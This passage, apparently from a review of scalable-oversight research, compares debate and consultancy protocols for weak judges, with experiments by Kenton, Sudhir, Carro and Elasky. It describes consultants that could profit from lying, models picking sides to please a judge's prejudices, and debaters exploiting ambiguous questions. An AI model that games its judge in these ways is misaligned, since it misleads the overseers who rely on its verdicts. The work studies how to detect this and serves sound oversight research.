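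Later experiments use the name more loosely. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*, Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its side but did not train it to be convincing, and neither did Recchia and colleagues. Such experiments measure how a judge responds to a model that is already fairly honest, but they can't show whether the model would stay honest if it were trained to be convincing.

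### Khan's objection

In a reply to the post, Akbir Khan, who led the GPT-4 Turbo debates about hidden stories, questioned the premise that the truth is easier to argue for. He wrote that this may hold in debate but that he saw no reason to expect it in consultancy. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one of them would accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two arguments, and comparing them is most of what helps the judge find the truth.

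On this view, how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. In debate, the judge's probabilities for the two answers have to sum to one, but in consultancy they don't. A consultancy judge might give 80% to a correct proof that the square root of 3 is irrational and, on another occasion, 85% to a slick false proof that it is rational. Training would then teach an open consultant to give the wrong answer every time, whereas assigned consultancy would leave the judge right half the time. Khan thought open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, where the main difficulty is a scheming model and a limited budget for checking it, than for scalable oversight, where the judge lacks expertise.

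Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable models, since interactions between arguments often matter. He also accepted that he might have overstated open consultancy's advantage over assigned consultancy. But he considered it an empirical question which tasks require an opponent.

The story experiments give Roger some support, since correct answers in Fleming's replication were more convincing on average even without an opponent. But an open consultant chooses which answer to defend on each question. Fleming's judge accepted the wrong answer on 27 of the 40 questions, and on those a consultant might lose little or no reward by lying. Roger expected models of that generation to be bad at predicting when a wrong answer would be easier to defend. A more capable model would presumably predict this better, so his premise is least secure for the models that most need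 supervision.

### A judge who believes everything

The choice between assigned and open consultancy has a large effect on judge accuracy, even if the judge doesn't change at all. If the consultant defends the correct answer a fraction *q* of the time, then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_C + (1-q)(1-a_I)$$

where *a<sub>C</sub>* and *a<sub>I</sub>* are again the rates at which the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers. A judge who believes everything has 100% for both, so the formula reduces to *q*. That judge scores 50% under assigned consultancy. Under open consultancy with a model that is right 90% of the time, the same judge scores 90% without having checked anything.

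| Invented judge | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy, consultant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50% | 90% |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 40% of wrong answers | 75% | 87% |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers | 90% | 90% |

The judge in the middle row can tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but would do better under open consultancy by trusting the consultant completely. The judge gains six points by catching 60% of the wrong answers but loses nine by rejecting 10% of the right ones.

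Recchia and colleagues found the same problem with real people. They gave 192 participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and its own answers were right on exactly three of the four questions. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but would have scored 75% by always adopting its answer. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, and they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments did not help significantly overall, but in an exploratory analysis they helped when the model was wrong.

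High accuracy under open consultancy therefore may not mean that the judge is supervising the model. One of the researchers who had used assigned consultancy in experiments replied to Roger's post and defended the even split for this reason. If the judge can already get 90% by deferring, a better protocol has little room to raise accuracy. Starting from 50% makes it easier to measure how much information the judge gets from the arguments. The researcher never intended assigned consultancy as a practical way to answer questions, and thought that open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate, in which training also shapes the debater's choice of answer. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful for studying how debate works, but wanted a stronger baseline in papers about how best to use an untrusted expert.

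This affects how to interpret claims that debate "beats consultancy". *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy for human judges when the consultant argued for the right answer 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions this condition in its summary of the earlier experiments, and adds that a person using a model normally reviews a single answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that the even split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They would have considered a clear win for debate over direct question answering across their tasks much stronger evidence.

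A win over assigned consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate is better than simply believing the model. But believing the model is sensible only if someone has established that it is usually right, which is what a supervisor needs to find out on questions that people can't check.

### Measuring how much a protocol rewards the truth

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) conclude in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. They describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it picked the correct one over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score very well on judge accuracy, even though it involves no oversight. Its score would also be a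 poor guide to results with a less honest future model. Assigning the sides at random removes this dependence on the model's honesty, but it guarantees a weak baseline, because half the time the judge hears only the wrong side.

Their replacement, the agent score difference (ASD), compares what a model would gain by arguing for the truth with what it would gain by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

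Here *p*<sub>⊤</sub> is the judge's probability for the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*<sub>⊥</sub> is the judge's probability for the false answer after a model has argued for it. The two numbers come from separate runs, so they need not sum to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who accepts any answer rated above 50% would then be right only half the time under assigned consultancy, but a model would still score slightly higher by arguing for the true answer. The ASD essentially turns Roger's condition that *c<sub>C</sub>* exceed *c<sub>I</sub>* into a score. OpenTrust gets zero because the judge gives 100% to whatever answer the model argues for.

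In the special case of simultaneous debate between identical models, the ASD is equivalent to a score of the judge's own answers. The judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so if the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the false answer gets 0.2 and the ASD is about 1.39.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with wrong answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to look plausible. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The arguing models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Besides debate and consultancy, they tested "Propaganda", in which the judge reads one argument and can't ask questions. This stands in for ordinary training on human feedback.

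They replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score in the experiment to avoid infinite values. On this scale, the ASD ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

For a judge working alone, the ASD measures how much a model would gain by agreeing with what the judge already thinks. When the ASDs are converted back into probabilities, the judge assigned the correct answer a probability of about 81% on average when working alone and about 85% after a simultaneous debate. Debate came first, but its lead over the unaided judge was small compared with its lead over consultancy.

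Consultancy's poor result is surprising, because the main difference from Propaganda is that the judge can ask questions. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation gives the consultant more opportunities to manipulate the judge. But the two conditions also used different instructions. The researchers told consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Models in the Propaganda condition received the debate instructions, which mentioned an opponent and didn't say that correctness was unimportant. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the instructions.

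More persuasive models produced higher ASDs in debate and in Propaganda, with no clear trend in consultancy. This result comes from only five model set-ups and one judge, and Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as a small demonstration. Their measure also relies on the assumption that a model told to defend a wrong answer behaves like one that lies without being told to. In addition, an average can hide individual questions on which lying is rewarded, and a trained consultant could learn to exploit them. Sudhir and colleagues propose examining the worst cases in future work.

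### Arguing with or against the model's own view

A model assigned the wrong answer might believe it, in which case the model isn't lying when it argues for it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate lying from being wrong by recording each model's view before it argued. They used moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. These questions have no agreed answer, so the experiment measured persuasion but could not measure the judge's accuracy.

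The researchers put 300 questions to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, repeating each question five times and then rewording it. They treated a model's most common answer as its prior belief and discarded a question if any model changed its answer after the rewording, which left 145 questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates and consultancies that followed.

Carro and colleagues had a model choose which side to defend before each consultancy and each debate with alternating turns. They first described the judge to it as someone likely to disagree with its recorded view. For example, a model that had put duty before retribution might be told that the judge favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often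 in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. So even without being trained to be convincing, the models chose sides partly according to what the judge wanted to hear. An open consultant would have the same incentive if it could guess the judge's prejudices.

The models then argued both for and against their recorded views. When they argued for what they had said they believed, all four had higher Elo ratings in debate and persuaded the judge more often in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

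The judge's own opinions are another possible explanation. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question and 78% of repeated consultancies, largely regardless of which model was arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. If the judge and the debaters tend to share moral views, a debater defending its own view is usually also defending the judge's, and would win more often even if it argued no better.

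A separate comparison of argument quality fits this explanation. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question, one for the model's recorded view and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the model's view as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt that this applies to language models. The side with the better-rated arguments usually did not persuade the judge. A developer who rewarded well-written arguments would therefore favour different outputs from one who rewarded winning, and on these questions neither could check the choice against a correct answer.

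## Weak judges across many tasks with nothing hidden

In the story experiments, the judge lacked a text that the debaters had read. But a person supervising a more capable model may have the same information and still be unable to follow the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the first broad test of whether such a judge does better with debate than when answering alone. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and generated about five million model outputs.

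### Nine tasks and six protocols

Every question had two possible answers, and the tasks fall into three families.

| Family | Tasks | What the judge can see |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation | The question, but not the text |
| Closed | MMLU (school and college subjects); GSM8K (word problems with answers in Python code); PrOntoQA (formal logic); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions); GPQA | Everything the debaters see |
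| Multimodal | MMMU (college-level questions with images) | Everything the debaters see |

For the word problems, a model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and the researchers kept one that gave the right result and one that didn't. The logic task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from statements such as "Fae is a cat". The correct answer is a valid chain of reasoning, and the wrong one is the same chain with each "is" and "is not" swapped. The researchers included GPQA in two families to compare the same questions with and without a hidden text.

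In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 did all the arguing. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, so the multimodal task had no weak judge.

Kenton and colleagues compared six protocols. Two were direct question answering, one without the text and one, used only on the reading tasks, with it. Assigned consultancy lasted three rounds, and the researchers ran every question twice so that the consultant defended each answer once. Debates also lasted three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time. In each round, each debater drafted four arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. The last two were open consultancy and open debate. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would give if asked directly, and the other has to oppose it.

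### Debate compared with a judge working alone

Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy in all three task families. The evidence is weakest for the multimodal family, which has only one task. Kenton and colleagues call the difference in that family significant in their main text but not in an appendix.

Direct question answering was harder to beat. The table shows how debate changed each judge's accuracy compared with answering alone without the text. Each *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two protocols were equally good.

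| Judge | Reading | Closed | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

On the reading tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But all four judges did better when they could read the text themselves than they did with debate, so debate is useful on these tasks only if the supervisor can't read the text.

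The closed tasks better match the problem debate is meant to solve. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because both were weaker than the debaters but probably strong enough to benefit from them. One did slightly better with debate, and the other's result was too uncertain to show a gain. The improvement had a *p*-value of 0.037, which isn't strong evidence when several judges were tested.

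The worse result for Gemini Pro 1.5 is easier to explain. In one of the word problems, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs for 120 pages. A judge that can work out that the answer is 5 hours doesn't need a debater to defend it, but it might accept the other debater's case for a wrong program, perhaps one that returns 300 because it leaves the answer in minutes.

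Let *s* be the judge's accuracy when working alone, *g* the share of its wrong answers that a debate corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that a debate overturns. Accuracy after the debate is then

$$\text{accuracy} = s(1-h) + (1-s)\,g$$

Suppose debates correct 40% of a judge's wrong answers and overturn 5% of its right ones. A judge who is right 60% of the time without debate would improve to 73%, but one who is right 90% of the time would fall to 89.5%, because it has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Gemma 7B has plenty of errors to correct, but Kenton and colleagues think it was too weak to learn much from the arguments.

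They also read 24 closed-task debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error. Often the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use that information.

The 12 failures on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked an interpretation that suited its answer. In two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The honest debater argued poorly in another two, the judge made a logical error in one, and the last question was impossible to settle without outside information. Training a debater on these verdicts would reward it for finding ambiguous wording.

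Another possible explanation is that the judges had little practice. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually choose training methods by how well models answer direct questions, which are also what users mostly ask. Judging a debate is less familiar, so they suggest training judges on it. Showing the judge up to six worked examples in its instructions made no significant difference, and asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or reduced its accuracy. The researchers suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

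The judges may also have seen some of the questions before, since all the tasks come from public datasets. When a reader asked about this, one of the researchers doubted that the team had checked it in depth and hoped that any effect would be similar across protocols. But judges need arguments less when they already remember the answer, so familiar questions could make direct question answering look better than it would on new ones.

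### When the model argues for its own answer

To tell whether training on the verdicts would reinforce a model's existing mistakes, Kenton and colleagues needed to know which answer the model would have given on its own, which assigning it a side doesn't reveal. Gemini Pro 1.5 correctly answered 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the multimodal ones when asked directly.

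The researchers then reused their existing transcripts. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions where the consultant defended the answer it gave when asked directly. For open debate, they kept all the debates and labelled the debater defending that answer as the protagonist, so judge accuracy is almost exactly the same as in ordinary debate. Open debate also measures how often the judge sides with the protagonist when the protagonist is right and when it is wrong.

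In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debate, they sided with the model's own answer less often. They did slightly worse than in open consultancy when that answer was right and much better when it was wrong.

Open debate didn't give higher accuracy than open consultancy overall. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. With Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, the two protocols were about equal on the closed and multimodal tasks, but weaker judges did better with open consultancy on the closed tasks. This is mostly because the model was usually right, so rejecting its answers tended to lower a judge's accuracy.

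But the less accurate protocol can give the better training signal. Suppose an open consultancy judge accepts 90% of the model's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, while an open debate judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones.

| Invented rates, 100 closed questions | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rewarded, out of 84 | 76 | 67 |
| Wrong answers rewarded, out of 16 | 14 | 8 |
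| Judge accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| Errors among rewarded answers | 16% | 11% |

The consultancy judge in this example is more accurate, but 16% of the answers it rewards are wrong, the same share as before it judged them, so its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct. This is why Kenton and colleagues conclude that open debate is less likely to amplify a model's errors.

Judges did about equally well in open and assigned consultancy when the consultant was defending the correct answer, but they did worse in open consultancy when it was defending a wrong one. This is probably because the questions Gemini Pro 1.5 gets wrong are harder than average, whereas an experimenter assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. If so, experiments with assigned answers underestimate how often a judge will accept a model's real mistakes.

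### Roger's comment and the correction

A comment by Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, led to the discovery of an error in the first version of its results. Kenton and colleagues had summarized the work in a post on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2024. Roger noticed that on the closed tasks, weak judges did only about as well with an open consultant as alone. This surprised him because they would have scored higher by believing everything the consultant said. He concluded that the judges' suspicion had cancelled out much of the benefit, though he thought the suspicion was legitimate because a judge cannot know that the consultant is honest.

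The researchers checked their code and found a different cause. When selecting transcripts for open consultancy, the code had used the answer the judge's model gave when asked directly, instead of the consultant's answer. A Gemma 7B judge therefore read only transcripts in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. That would explain why the consultant seemed to make no difference, because a judge that reads only support for its first answer will usually keep it.

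After the correction, weak judges with an open consultant were about as accurate as the consultant answering alone, and more accurate than judges in open debate. The protagonist's win rate in open debate rose slightly, but debate accuracy didn't change. The researchers acknowledged that it was somewhat bad for open debate to do worse, and that they hadn't tried a fully open version, in which both debaters choose their answers and may agree. They thought that version would be a fairer comparison.

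Roger wasn't surprised that open consultancy did badly when the consultant was mistaken, because he sees it as a way to find out what a model believes rather than to catch its errors. His proposal uses no judge after training, but the researchers still thought it made sense to score the judge's verdict, since a consultant would receive that verdict as feedback in training. The two sides were measuring different things. The corrected results favour open consultancy for getting the best answer from a model that is already honest, but open debate for rewarding correct answers more than incorrect ones.

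Roger most wanted an experiment that trained a consultant to be as convincing as possible and let it choose its side. This would test his premise that the truth is easier to argue for. He suggested a harder version with a small extra reward for bad behaviour, to test whether training pushes the consultant toward honesty or whether a good result was luck. A version needing fewer resources would generate eight arguments for each answer and submit whichever the judge found most convincing. But he noted that this would in effect give the consultant perfect knowledge of the judge, which no current model had.

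Another commentator objected more broadly that a weak judge could be expected to lose accuracy by doing anything other than trusting Gemini Pro 1.5, because the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Trust, the commentator argued, would fail in exactly the cases where oversight matters most. One of the researchers replied that, in theory, debate should let a judge do better than by trusting the model, even when the models aren't deceptive, and that the objection claimed too much on the basis of mixed results.

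### Stronger debaters and longer debates

Khan and colleagues found that judges of story debates became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. To see whether this applied to other tasks, Kenton and colleagues paired five debaters against one another: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without best-of-4 selection. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, and they converted the results into Elo ratings.

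All five debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer. On the reading tasks, this advantage grew only slightly with the debater's overall rating, and it showed no clear trend on the closed tasks. Judge accuracy also rose with stronger debaters on the reading tasks and changed little on the closed ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge who can't see the text depends more on what the debaters provide. The debates in this comparison consisted only of opening statements, so they couldn't show whether stronger debaters are also better at rebuttal.

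The ratings may be slightly biased. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than expected from its general ability, possibly because models favour text from their own family.

Best-of-4 selection, in which Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four drafts and chose the most persuasive, raised the model's rating but did not significantly improve judge accuracy. Judges also did about as well after one round as after three. The researchers consider both results mildly negative for debate as a training method. However, the selected arguments may have suited the judge less well than those in Khan and colleagues' study, where a model resembling the judge chose the drafts.

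The main limitation is that Kenton and colleagues didn't train any of the models to debate or to judge. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, the models' earlier training may have made them worse at defending wrong answers, and rewarding a model for winning could remove that weakness. The experiments also used AI judges rather than people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and later studies test newer ones. As a next step, the researchers proposed training debaters and consultants on the judges' verdicts, hoping to improve both the judges' accuracy and the debaters' own ability at the tasks.

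## Critics as a source of reward labels for code and logic

Kenton and colleagues thought that a fairer test of debate would let the second model agree with the first when it found nothing wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) followed this suggestion in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. In their setup, a proposer solves a problem, a critic decides whether the solution is correct and argues for that view, and a weaker judge, which sees the whole problem and solution, labels the solution right or wrong. The labels could serve as rewards in training, but the researchers didn't train a model on them.

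Two of the researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, had already tried something similar. In February 2026, they reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. Showing the judge only the answers worked as well as or better than both methods in nearly every condition. The worst result came from a version in which two models each wrote a program and then debated. The judge accepted 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 39% after double consultancy and 30% when it saw only the programs. When both programs were wrong, the judge tended to judge as if one side had to be right.

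Elasky and Nakasako at first blamed their judges for being too credulous, but later put more of the blame on the programming dataset. An automated review flagged problems such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests in 57% of its tasks. A critic could truthfully warn that a sound program would fail a test, even though the fault was in the test. The new experiments used different datasets and only one proposer.

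### From the answer alone to a full debate

The programming problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems in which a program must pass hidden tests. The logic problems came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Each pair of models worked on either 975 to 988 programming problems or 119 to 120 puzzles.

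The researchers compared answer-only judging and open consultancy with two versions of debate. In the single-critique version, the judge sees the proposer's answer and the critic's first message, in which the critic agrees or disagrees with the answer and gives reasons. In full debate, the proposer and critic then exchange further speeches, which they write at the same time.

The proposer's answer was usually the same in all four, so any difference came from what else the judge read. The Gemini pair was the exception because its consultancies used some different answers.

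Each of the five pairings used a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one from the same family as judge. The stronger model solved 9 to 13 percentage points more of the programming problems than the judge. The gap was much larger on the puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61% and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 29%.

### A measure that penalizes agreeing with everything

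Since the proposers were usually right, a judge could be fairly accurate without checking anything. Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge who accepted every answer from Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time. They therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognizes right answers and how well it recognizes wrong ones:

$$F_{\text{right}} = \frac{2A}{2A+E}, \qquad F_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2R}{2R+E}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_{\text{right}} + F_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

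*A* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *R* is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and *E* is the number of mistaken verdicts of either kind. A judge that accepts everything has an *R* of zero, so *F*<sub>wrong</sub> is zero too. In the Opus example, such a judge has a macro-F1 of only 37.8 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The results on that scale were:

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Answer only | Open consultancy | Single critique | Full debate |
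|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points for both the larger Qwen pair and Gemini, and by 15.7 for Opus. For the other two pairs, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant. The experiment was large enough to rule out a big improvement in those pairs, but it could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points.

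Answer-only judging is the more useful baseline for a developer because it takes the least work to get a label from the judge. Debate beat it by 17, 19 and 15 points in the three pairs that improved, and by one point or less in the other two. This is a better result than Kenton and colleagues found on closed tasks, although their judges had to choose between two answers rather than grade one.

Giving the judge more to read did not by itself explain the gain. In a preliminary check on the programming problems, the researchers added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

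### How many wrong answers earn a reward

Compared with consultancy, debate mainly reduced false acceptance. The table shows both kinds of error as a share of all problems for the three judges that improved.

| Judge | Protocol | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Answer only | 17.0% | 4.7% |
| | Open consultancy | 16.0% | 3.5% |
| | Full debate | 8.7% | 3.4% |
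| Gemini 3 Flash | Answer only | 13.3% | 10.8% |
| | Open consultancy | 18.3% | 0.8% |
| | Full debate | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Answer only | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| | Open consultancy | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| | Full debate | 18.5% | 0.8% |

Moving from consultancy to debate lowered false acceptance by 7.3 points for Qwen, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Opus. Most answers were right, so these drops are large relative to the number of wrong ones. About 26% of the Qwen proposer's programs were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly three in five of those under consultancy and one in three under debate.

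If a developer used these labels to decide which of 1,000 Qwen programs to reward, consultancy would lead to about 860 rewards, 160 of them for wrong programs. Debate would lead to about 790, with 87 for wrong programs. Either method would reward about 700 correct programs, but debate would reduce the share of wrong ones among the rewarded examples from 19% to 11%. Elasky and colleagues consider this reduction the most important kind of improvement for a reward label.

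One-sided explanations also misled the judge on the logic puzzles. When Opus 4.6 explained its answers, the judge stopped rejecting most of the right ones, but it accepted many more wrong ones. Adding a critic reversed most of that increase, though the Opus judge still accepted slightly more wrong answers after a debate than when it saw the answers alone. Its macro-F1 was higher after a debate because it almost stopped rejecting right answers. The share of errors among accepted answers fell from about 29% to 24%, but nearly half of all wrong answers would still have earned a reward.

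### Why only three pairs improved

A critic does not always help, even when checking an answer is easier than producing one. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at grading answers (76% to 91% correct) than at solving problems (60% to 74%), but two of the pairs gained nothing from debate.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the three successful pairs, the critic's own decisions to agree or disagree scored roughly 12 to 20 macro-F1 points higher than answer-only judging. The smaller Qwen critic was less than a point better than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was worse.

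The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. The successful judges did so in 91% to 100% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate, and the smaller Qwen judge fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified these classifications, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

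In one gpt-oss debate, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic named that input, but the judge never worked through the program's steps. Instead, it wrote a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for 0, which the program didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

#### A successful debate in detail

In another programming problem, the program has to build a tree, a hierarchy in which every item except the root has one parent. It receives the number of items, *n*, and a target, *s*. An item's subtree consists of the item and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees have to add up to *s*. With three items, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1 if two items sit directly under the root, or 3, 2 and 1 if the items form a chain, so the total can only be 5 or 6.

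Qwen3.5-122B's program rejected any target below *n*, when it should have rejected any target below 2*n* − 1. Given three items and a target of 3, it answered "Yes" and produced a tree with a total of 5. When the judge saw only the program, it went through the examples in the problem statement, found no error and accepted the program. After the debate, the judge traced the program step by step with three items and a target of 3, and rejected it.

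The published transcript differs from Elasky and colleagues' account of this case, in which the critic pointed out the correct lower limit and the judge confirmed it. The critic had agreed that the program was correct. While preparing its first speech after that, it worked out the limit of 2*n* − 1 and noticed that the program might fail. But it took its instructions to mean that it couldn't change its position, so it argued that the program was right. The judge may have seen this reasoning, since the proposer's next speech seems to respond to it. The judge marked both the program and the critic wrong.

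The researchers' main logic puzzle example is similar. The critic noticed a suspicious repeated pattern but dropped the objection and endorsed the wrong grid. The judge then returned to the pattern and rejected the answer. Both examples are good evidence that a judge can do its own checking, but neither shows a judge being persuaded by a critic who disagreed.

#### Does the judge add anything?

The critic and judge were usually about equally accurate. The critic's decisions were correct on about 89% of the Qwen programs, 91% of the Gemini puzzles and 78% of the Opus puzzles. The judges' verdicts after a full debate were correct on 88%, 92% and 81%, respectively. A developer could have used the critic's decisions as labels instead of the judges' verdicts and lost little accuracy.

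In the June 2026 version of their post, Elasky and colleagues are more doubtful about how much the judges verified. They report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many answers it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge was probably accepting the critic's opinion without checking it much of the time. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because problems that fool a critic are also likely to be harder for the judge. A judge that only copied the critic would also have got every case wrong when the critic was wrong.

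But this weakens the second condition, because a judge can work through an example and appear to be checking while still relying on the critic for its conclusion. The two unsuccessful pairs also failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Testing a pair with a much better critic and a judge that doesn't check would help to separate their effects.

### One critique was enough

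Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, the verdict after one critique matched the verdict after a full debate on 94% to 99% of problems, and the macro-F1 scores were statistically indistinguishable. In the smaller Qwen pair, the extra speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but the judge did no better overall.

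In reply to a reader's question, the researchers explained that rebuttals were everything after the proposer's answer and the critic's first message. That includes the proposer's whole defence of its answer, so the judge did just as well without it.

One likely reason is that the critic agreed with the proposer on 70% to 79% of problems in the successful pairs, so most of the further speeches came from two models defending the same answer. The result is weaker evidence about rebuttals between models that disagree, and it doesn't show whether rebuttals would be useful in training, where debaters could learn to use them better.

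The shorter version is clearly the better choice for labelling answers without training. If the proposer's answer already exists, a critique and verdict from the larger Qwen pair cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with 6 cents for a full debate.

### Sensitivity to the prompt and the judge

The programming judge's original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the program itself. This sometimes backfired. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge wrongly reported a bug that the program explicitly guarded against.

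When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score rose from 69.2 to 77.4 in consultancy and only from 83.3 to 84.7 in debate. This cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3. The smaller figure is the safer estimate because the original prompt made consultancy worse. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores under every protocol, partly because it began returning badly formatted verdicts. The researchers didn't repeat the logic experiments with a simpler prompt, so the gains for Gemini and Opus could also depend on the prompt's wording.

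The critic helped less when the judge was stronger. When Qwen3.5-122B judged copies of itself, it scored 80.5 with consultancy and 83.7 with debate. With the simpler prompt, the difference shrank to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. Debate scores stayed between 83 and 85 with every judge and prompt tested, as one would expect if the critic's ability set the limit.

### Objections and the mathematics results

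A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections in the comments on the post. The first was that macro-F1 could unfairly favour debate. A judge who guesses at random scores higher by accepting half the answers than by accepting 90% of them, and consultancy makes judges accept more answers.

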